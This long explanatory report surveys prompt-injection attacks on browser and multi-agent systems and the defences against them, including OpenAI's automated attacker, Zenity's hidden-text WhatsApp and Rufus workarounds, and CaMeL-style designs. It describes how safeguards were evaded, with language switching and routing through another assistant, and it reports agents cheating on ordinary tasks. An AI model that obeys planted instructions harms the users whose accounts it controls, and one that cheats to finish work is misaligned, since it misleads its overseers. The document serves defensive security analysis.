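Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. It promises on its website to publish every result, and it hides model names from contestants. The published results do not obviously favour its partners. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection. On the tracker's test of whether agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%.

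Partners could still gain an advantage without anyone altering a score. After the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, to help them improve their defences. It also built a benchmark from the same pool of attacks. A developer that trained on the attacks it received would probably do better on that benchmark than one that received none, but the improvement might not extend to new attacks. Gray Swan says it keeps the tracker's test items private to keep them out of training data, which should reduce this problem if they are also withheld from partners.

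Gray Swan also has its own products. On 2 December, it added prompt-injection results to the tracker for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If the company sells that version, the tracker now compares one of its products with other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot easily check the tracker's rankings because its test items are private. Gray Swan gave the full data from the prompt-injection competition to Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, which do not depend on developers for income and can analyse the attacks themselves. If Gray Swan also gave them the tracker's test items, they could verify the scores without making the attacks public.

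## ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent trained against an automated attacker

Competitions like Gray Swan's rely on people to find new attacks. For its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model to find them, then retrained the browser's agent to resist them. In a December 2025 post describing this work, the company conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

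### An agent with the user's logins

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 and offered its agent mode to paying subscribers as a preview (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). The agent looks at web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser. Users can ask it to fill a shopping basket or deal with their email, and it needs no passwords if they are already logged in to those accounts.

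Ordinary browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading a mailbox on another, even when both are open. The rule does not stop an agent that acts as the user from working across sites, because users are free to move between them. Text on a forum page can therefore lead the agent to act in the user's mailbox.

Brave, which makes a rival browser, raised this problem on the day Atlas came out. According to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, Brave had found that nearly invisible text in a screenshot could act as a command to Perplexity's Comet browser, and that just visiting a malicious page could trigger a similar attack in another browser, Fellou. Brave had a commercial reason to criticise competitors, but Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that within hours of the launch, other people were showing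 how a few words in a Google Doc could change Atlas's behaviour.

A browser agent may also encounter planted text in email attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and social media posts. If an injection works, the attacker can use the agent to do most of what the user could, including sending money and deleting files stored online. A logged-in Atlas agent therefore met all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta and could also do other kinds of damage.

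### The hardening loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle that starts with the attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. The injections are meant to make the browser agent complete a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. These tasks can take many steps, and the attacker may get no feedback on whether it succeeded until the end. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle such delayed feedback.

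The attacker can send a draft of an attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as though it had come across the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before settling on a final version. The record is much more informative than a pass or fail result. For example, it might show that the agent read the planted instruction but found it suspicious, in which case the attacker could try a more plausible pretext. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so outside attackers have less to learn from.

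OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to the attacks that currently work. The usual way to write the aim of such adversarial training is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; P(\text{attacker } \phi \text{ succeeds against agent } \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters and $\phi$ for the attacker's. The attacker looks for the most damaging injections, and the agent's training makes those less likely to work. As with the training in *CoER*, the maximum covers only attacks that this attacker can find, so a low success rate does not prove that the agent is robust.

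OpenAI also uses the records to find weaknesses outside the model and improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it places in the model's context, and other safeguards. When it sees real attackers using a new technique, it can add that technique to the same cycle.

In the example OpenAI published, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the email, treats its instructions as authoritative and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. Dir.bg's *OpenAI признава*, a Bulgarian news report, adds that the updated system detects and blocks this attack.

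OpenAI says that its attacker can get an agent to carry out harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks got a model to output a particular phrase or make a single wrong tool call. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

But OpenAI did not publish how often the attacks succeeded before or after retraining, so readers cannot tell how much the update reduced the risk. It also did not say whether the retrained agent had become worse at ordinary tasks. The most useful figure would be the success rate of a new attacker trained against the updated agent, because fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, as Nasr and colleagues showed.

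### Ranking instructions by authority

In the resignation letter example, the model failed to follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks text from tools, including web pages and emails, below the user's requests. A model that followed it would never let an email replace the user's task.

In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, the training data Guo and colleagues used to teach GPT-5 Mini the hierarchy. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's 2024 version used language models to grade the answers, whereas the new one uses short computer programs. Programs are harder to fool than a model acting as judge. Each task combines a simple rule from a trusted source, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", with a lower-ranked message meant to make the model break it. Guo and colleagues kept the rules simple so that a failure would show that the model had obeyed the wrong source, not that the task was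 too hard.

When the researchers left out the tasks that penalise needless refusals, the model resisted attacks slightly better, but its helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the closest published figure to a success rate for the Atlas attacks. The company tested GPT-5 Mini on an internal set of injections like the one it had demonstrated on an older version of Atlas. Training on IH-Challenge raised the share of injections the model resisted from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, an academic benchmark, the share rose only from 88% to 91%. The 100% result is for a small model and a fixed set of attacks, so it does not show how well the Atlas agent would have done.

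People who could adjust their attacks still succeeded. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to make the models break the rules in IH-Challenge. Each worker received several assignments, each pairing one system with one type of task. Workers who succeeded on a pairing shared its bounty, usually $510. In the table, the monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks every reply.

| System | Average attempts per assignment | Attempts that succeeded | Assignments that ended in success |
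|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini after training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini after training, with a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Most pairings went to 17 workers. If each worker had an independent 11.7% chance against the trained model, at least one of the 17 would succeed about 88% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because some types of task were harder than others, but a determined group would still have a good chance of succeeding.

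Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the trained GPT-5 Mini. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose throughout training. The monitor slowed this rise. Against fixed attacks, however, extra safeguards of this kind added little to the trained model's robustness, and some reduced it. A developer who tested only with fixed attacks might therefore discard a safeguard that helps against an attacker that learns. The attacker's improvement also suggests why OpenAI wants to keep repeating its hardening loop, since an agent that resists today's attacker may not resist one that has trained against it.

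The *IH-Benchmark* results showed that models' understanding of the hierarchy is still unreliable. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can internally give a user's request more weight than the higher-ranked instruction it contradicts. Some tests are also less demanding than real use. McCauley and colleagues point out that IHEval, an earlier benchmark, supplies the tool calls and their results in advance. A browser agent has to choose its own actions, and one bad choice can affect everything it does afterwards.

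### Confirmations and logged-out browsing

Because some injections will work, OpenAI also limits what a hijacked agent can do. The agent should ask the user before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. In logged-out mode, it browses without access to the user's accounts. Users can also choose to log in to only the sites a task requires. Fortune (2025) describes another control, Watch Mode, which is meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites.

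Logged-out mode is the most dependable of these because it works even if nobody recognises the attack. An agent that is not logged in to a mailbox cannot send email from it, even when the user wants a reply sent. The mode suits jobs such as comparing prices, but many people want an agent because it can use their accounts.

For tasks that need an account, OpenAI recommends giving the agent specific instructions, because a broad request like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easy for a planted instruction to look like part of the task.

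Confirmations depend on the user's attention. Suppose an injection gets the agent to propose a harmful action with probability $s$, and the user notices the problem with probability $v$. The chance of harm is then

$$s(1-v).$$

If $s$ is 1% and users catch nine bad requests in ten, the risk falls to 0.1%. If approving many harmless requests has made them so inattentive that they catch only one bad request in ten, the risk is still 0.9%. This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. Constant requests can also annoy people so much that they turn the protection off, as *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found with coding agents.

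A request for approval may also look like a normal part of the task. Someone who has just asked for an out-of-office reply expects the agent to use email, and might approve a message without reading it. OpenAI does not explain why the confirmation step for sending email failed to stop the resignation letter.

Asking less often would keep users more alert, but the developer would then have to decide in advance which actions are serious enough to require confirmation. The security company Zenity showed how hard this is at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, Zenity's researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page instructed the agent to open WhatsApp, where the user was logged in, and message every contact, which it did. Each message invited the recipient to sign up as well, so the attack could spread.

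The researchers mixed their instructions with the user's real request and claimed that the WhatsApp contacts were fake users in a test. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports that they also wrote the hidden text in Hebrew because Atlas's filters had been built to catch threats in English. Switching languages is an old way of getting past safeguards. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January, shortly after the post about the hardening loop, so the automated attacker had apparently not led OpenAI to close this gap.

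In another test, Zenity got Atlas to put a tablet in the basket of a logged-in Amazon account and add a delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. The researchers then had it ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. They didn't need to deceive Rufus, because the request came from the customer's account. As websites add their own assistants, browser agents will have more ways around safeguards that, like these, cover only the agent's own clicks.

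### How Google and Anthropic compare

The security company Zenity found more than 20 security problems in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and judged Atlas the best protected of the products it tested. This is one company's opinion, but it suggests that the successful attacks on Atlas were not due to unusually weak defences.

Fox News reports that Google and Anthropic, like OpenAI, favour layered defences and continual testing, and that both have argued for building controls into the system around the model. Anthropic has published more figures, including the test in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with extra safeguards. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users face, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

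OpenAI's post on Atlas gives no figure comparable to Google's. The closest Google result is 6 successful attacks in 80 scenarios, from Kurakin and colleagues' smaller test, which used AgentDojo's simulated tools instead of a real browser. The attackers in the two companies' tests also had different methods and budgets, so the results do not show whose agent is safer.

### Is it enough to raise the cost?

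OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which people have reduced but never eliminated. It hopes to find weaknesses sooner and fix them faster, so that attacks become more difficult and expensive. A criminal who wants to make money will attack only if

$$N s V > C,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents that read the injection, $s$ is its success rate, $V$ is the average gain from each success and $C$ is the cost of developing the attack. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop, reaches 10,000 agents and earns $200 from each one it hijacks. At a success rate of 1%, it brings in $20,000. At 0.1%, it brings in $2,000 and is not worth the trouble.

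But if the same injection keeps working until 100,000 agents have read it, it is profitable again even at 0.1%. OpenAI's emphasis on responding quickly makes sense because a fast repair reduces $N$, even when it comes too late for the first victims.

Critics think the remaining risk is too high for an agent with access to people's accounts. ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* reports that analysts at the research firm Gartner have told companies to ban AI browsers. Dir.bg quotes Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz, who sees the risk as a product of autonomy and access. Browser agents have a good deal of both. Other sceptics in the Dir.bg report doubt that the benefits yet justify the danger. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) cites experts who call the risks "a feature not a bug".

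The comparison with scams supports OpenAI up to a point. Companies give staff access to email and bank accounts even though some will fall for a scam. OpenAI's long-term goal is for people to trust an agent as they would a capable, security-conscious colleague. But copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, unlike employees, who make different mistakes.

The economic argument is also weaker for valuable targets. If an attacker could take $2 million through a finance director's browser, a 1% chance of success would be worth $20,000, and the attack would need to reach only that one agent. Making attacks more expensive protects most people from mass fraud, but it does not make a browser agent safe for someone with access to a company's money or secrets.

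Zenity wants fixed barriers, rather than a model's judgement, to determine which actions are allowed. Brave similarly recommends that browsers keep the agent separate from ordinary browsing and require the user to take part in sensitive operations. OpenAI replies that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. A rule that keeps an agent out of a bank account is easy to enforce, but one that lets it pay only the right bills requires some judgement about what the user wants.

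### OpenAI's defences after Atlas

OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026, less than a year after its launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes this as a reorganisation, not a retreat from AI browsing. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the browser agent has moved into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI says it has also carried over the stronger protections it developed for Atlas. The new version can also log in to accounts and download files, so it needs those protections at least as much.

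OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four layers of defence. The company trains a model to behave as intended, runs it in a sandbox (a restricted environment), blocks certain harmful behaviour and monitors what the model does. It applies these layers from research through internal use to public release, and the approach is meant to deal with both misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model.

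*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes one of these layers. When Codex runs commands on a user's computer, the sandbox restricts which files they can change and which network connections they can make. The user can adjust these limits, which still apply if an injection deceives the model.

This kind of sandbox is less useful for a browser agent, because much of the harm can happen on sites the user has allowed. In Zenity's WhatsApp attack, the agent needed only a permitted site and an account that was already open. To stop such an attack, OpenAI still has to rely on the model to ignore the planted text, on another safeguard to block the messages, or on the user to notice.

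## CaMeL, a design meant to hold when the model is deceived

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's design for agents, surrounds the model with ordinary software that limits what it can do if it is deceived. Its designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, assume in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that an attacker can use planted text to deceive any model that reads outside content. In later tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections but also kept agents from completing many ordinary tasks.

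### The two-model pattern

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads outside content. That content goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out the privileged model's instructions.

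Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. It then tells the controller to have the quarantined model summarise VAR1, store the summary as VAR2 and display VAR2 to the user. The privileged model handles only the names of these variables, so instructions in the email never reach it. It sees output itself only when the controller can check that output, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

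Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues found another weakness, and Willison (2025) repeats their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan is unchanged.

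### How CaMeL runs a task

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program, written in a restricted version of Python, before anything reads the notes. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
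document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The designers call these tags capabilities, using the word more loosely than Hardy did.

The tags follow the data. The address comes from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a standard rule for combining such tags. If a value $v$ depends on $x$ and $y$, then

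$$\text{sources}(v) = \text{sources}(x) \cup \text{sources}(y), \qquad \text{readers}(v) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule about which values the tool may receive. For example, an email policy might let a message go out automatically only if the user already trusts the address and the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user whether to send it.

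| Step | Ordinary notes | Notes with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| The privileged model writes the program | The five lines above | The same five lines |
| The quarantined model finds the address | Bob's address | Possibly the attacker's address |
| The quarantined model finds the document's name | The right document | Possibly another document |
| The interpreter checks the email | The user trusts Bob's address, so the email goes out | The user does not know the attacker's address, so the interpreter asks first |

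If the planted text is an instruction to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because no line of the program deletes anything. If it replaces Bob's address with the attacker's, the attack stops at the last line, unless the user approves the email without looking at the address. But the planted text can instead change only the document's name, and Bob then receives the wrong document if he has permission to read it.

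The policy also causes some unnecessary questions. If Bob has just changed his address, the interpreter asks the user even when nobody has tampered with the notes.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Under the guarantee defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), outside content can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add new ones. The interpreter also enforces the policies on every tool call. Neither protection requires a model to recognise an attack. Both assume that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so if a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, the attacker's instructions can still end up in the program.

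An attacker can do harm by influencing which branch a program takes. For example, if a program pays a bill when the quarantined model classifies it as overdue and files it otherwise, planted text could trigger the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It matters more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they need plans with many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for these agents in which the privileged model writes the loops and branches before the system observes the screen. A separate check aborts the run if it detects an attack.

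CaMeL does not guarantee that the content is correct. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the boss. Planted text in the calendar cannot change the recipient or add another action, but it can change the email's content. A summary shown to the user can likewise contain a lie or a request to do something unwise.

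Information can also leak through side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. No request contains the number, but whoever runs the website can learn it by counting the requests. Errors that occur only for certain secrets also leak information, as do steps whose duration depends on the secret. Developers can limit such loops or ask the user to confirm them, but Costa and colleagues point out that blocking every indirect leak would essentially mean forbidding an agent to send anything out once it had read something confidential.

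How well CaMeL protects data depends on its policies. If the email policy allows any recipient, the attacker in Bob's example gets the document. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain these policies and may tire of approving actions. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller warn of a similar problem on a larger scale in companies, where an organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) helps by extending CaMeL to check a program against the policies before it runs.

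#### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Some requests leave the choice of actions to the outside content. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the privileged model cannot write the program because it has not read the list. It can prepare branches for a few likely items, but not for every item the list might contain.

Costa and colleagues counted the AgentDojo tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads. These tasks make up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but over 40% of those in banking and workplace chat.

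Requests that leave the action open are also the most dangerous for an ordinary agent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack hijacked an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the action open, compared with 64% and 43% for two groups of more specific requests. These results support OpenAI's advice to give a browser agent specific instructions. They also mean that many of the tasks CaMeL gives up would be risky to give to any agent.

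### Tests of security and usefulness

CaMeL's designers claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks, but their reference for this figure leads to an unrelated paper, so it may be unreliable.

The most useful independent test is by Ma and colleagues, because their attacks adapt to the defence. A language model writes an injection and revises it over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. These attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with no defence. Of the ten defences they tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

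Two other defences, Progent and ROPE, came close to CaMeL's security but reduced task completion much less, by at most 7 percentage points each. Progent checks tool calls against written rules, and ROPE tracks where values come from. The adaptive attacks still succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. ROPE and *AutoDojo* have the same first author, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

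*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences with new attacks built from a taxonomy of injections. The attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no defence, 2.5% with CaMeL and 7.5% with PromptArmor, a research method in which a language model removes suspected injections from what the agent reads. But the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's security advantage over PromptArmor may come from only two cases. The attacks were also not adapted to each defence, and Nasr and colleagues' retest showed that filters do much worse against adapted attacks.

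#### When agents instruct other agents

Many products now divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee can fail when those agents pass messages to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, and ran CaMeL separately on each. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted request to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

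The first two agents followed their programs correctly. But the coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the outsider. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness affects any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with a tool that returns untrusted content, because some user request will make one agent's instructions depend on that content.

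The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The receiving agent's privileged model can read the part containing trusted instructions but not the part containing values from tools. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested both versions on AgentDojo's tasks, with the tools divided among several agents. Each figure in the table is the attack success rate over 949 tasks with planted text.

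| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Flash Lite's low rate without CaMeL probably reflects its limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. The researchers used no policies in these tests, so the results measure how well CaMeL protects an agent's plan, not data. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.

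#### What CaMeL costs

On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 professional tasks for several agents, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

The drop occurs partly because an ordinary agent can read a tool's output before choosing how to use it, whereas CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for output it never sees. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

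Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL also roughly doubles the number of calls to language models. At one to two seconds per call, the quarantined model would take 10 to 20 seconds to read ten emails one after another. This estimate is based on GPT-4's published speeds, not on measurements of CaMeL. The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the privileged one because its work is simpler. It could even run on the user's own computer, so the company that supplies the privileged model would never see the user's emails.

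### Other ways to limit a deceived agent

#### Microsoft's FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES, an agent that plans as it goes. Like CaMeL, it uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. An ordinary agent with such tracking soon becomes useless, because everything it decides after reading one untrusted email is also untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables and showing the planning model only the trusted parts of a tool's output.

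If the next step depends on the hidden text, the planner can query a quarantined model but restrict the form of the answer, such as a yes or no to whether any email requests a meeting. A yes or no is too short to carry a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the planner can add the meeting to the calendar using details the quarantined model extracts. An attacker can still get an unwanted meeting added, but cannot make the agent send a file.

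The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the restricted answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks needed. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, no attack succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. Averaged over the benchmark's four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with the same policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 points.

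#### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from universities and companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft, describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
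| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading outside content | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
| Two models | Willison's pattern of 2023 | Corrupt the values in the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the content that the program handles |
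| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

The last pattern deals with malicious users, for instance one who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount.

The patterns are most practical when a developer knows what the agent is for. A customer-service chatbot that can only send links to orders and settings pages does not need CaMeL, because a fixed list of actions is enough. The researchers applied the patterns to ten applications, including a booking assistant, a CV screener and a coding agent.

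#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to harmful actions other than data theft.

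An email assistant could follow the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A CaMeL agent can have all three properties because one model chooses the actions and a different model reads untrusted text.

Developers can apply the Rule of Two without writing an interpreter, but they have to classify the agent's access correctly. The agent in the Cline break-in, for example, might have seemed to lack sensitive access, because the attacker reached the publishing credentials indirectly, through shared files. Meta also admits that the rule poorly suits agents that run in the background, with nobody there to approve their actions.

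#### Least privilege and sandboxing

Least privilege is the old rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. A sandbox, like the one around OpenAI's Codex, enforces those limits from outside the program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that every agent use these measures as far as possible, whichever pattern it follows.

Removing unnecessary tools is easy and works surprisingly well. In one defence Costa and colleagues tested, a model chose the tools it needed for the task before it read anything else, and the system switched off the rest. This cut the number of successful attacks from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks are harder to prevent this way, because an agent that has to send email can also send the wrong email. A sandbox that permits email has the same limitation. CaMeL's policies can distinguish the right email from the wrong one by checking where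 the recipient's address came from.

### Is the loss of flexibility worth it?

Those CaMeL results all come from benchmarks, not from products with real users. Guidance from large developers is looser. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds, and warns that a valid login does not establish which actions the agent is authorised to take. Microsoft has published a tutorial on FIDES for developers who want to try information-flow control.

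People buy general-purpose agents largely to avoid planning every step, so a design that requires a plan in advance removes much of their appeal. Tallam and Miller think CaMeL treats too many kinds of untrusted data as equally dangerous. They would let an agent read a calendar freely, ask for a quick confirmation before it moves a file, and keep the full checks for actions such as payments. The agent would ask fewer questions, but someone would still have to sort actions into these groups.

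The critics' best evidence is GPT-5.5's result in the table. None of the 949 attacks worked on the model even without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its score, yet CaMeL made the strongest models noticeably less useful on AssetOpsBench. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that these attacks were fixed in advance, and that people who adapt their attacks have hijacked every leading model in large competitions. That is a good reply, but it does not show that the remaining risk justifies the loss of usefulness for every user.

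A rough calculation can help. Let $u$ be the share of tasks that CaMeL prevents an agent from completing and $V$ the value of a task. Let $m$ be the share of tasks in which the agent reads planted text, $s$ the chance that the text works, and $L$ the loss when it does. If CaMeL stops all such attacks, it is worth using when

$$m\,s\,L > u\,V.$$

Suppose that CaMeL prevents an agent from completing 13.4% of its tasks, that the agent meets planted text once in 10,000 tasks, and that 2% of these attacks succeed. CaMeL is then worthwhile only if the loss from a successful attack is more than 67,000 times the value of a task. The loss would almost certainly be smaller for an agent that compares shoe prices, but it could easily be that large for an agent that can pay a company's suppliers, which attackers would also target more often.

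Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would rather give up general-purpose agents, which they think are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while built on the current kind of language model. They think developers should ask which useful agents they can secure now. A company could follow this advice for part of its work by using CaMeL for payments and other tasks with predictable steps, and letting a less restricted agent do research in a browser that is not logged in to anything.

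Stronger models should complete more tasks under CaMeL, since they write better programs and make fewer mistakes with hidden values. Some tasks will still fail, because even a perfect planner cannot write the steps for a to-do list it is not allowed to read.
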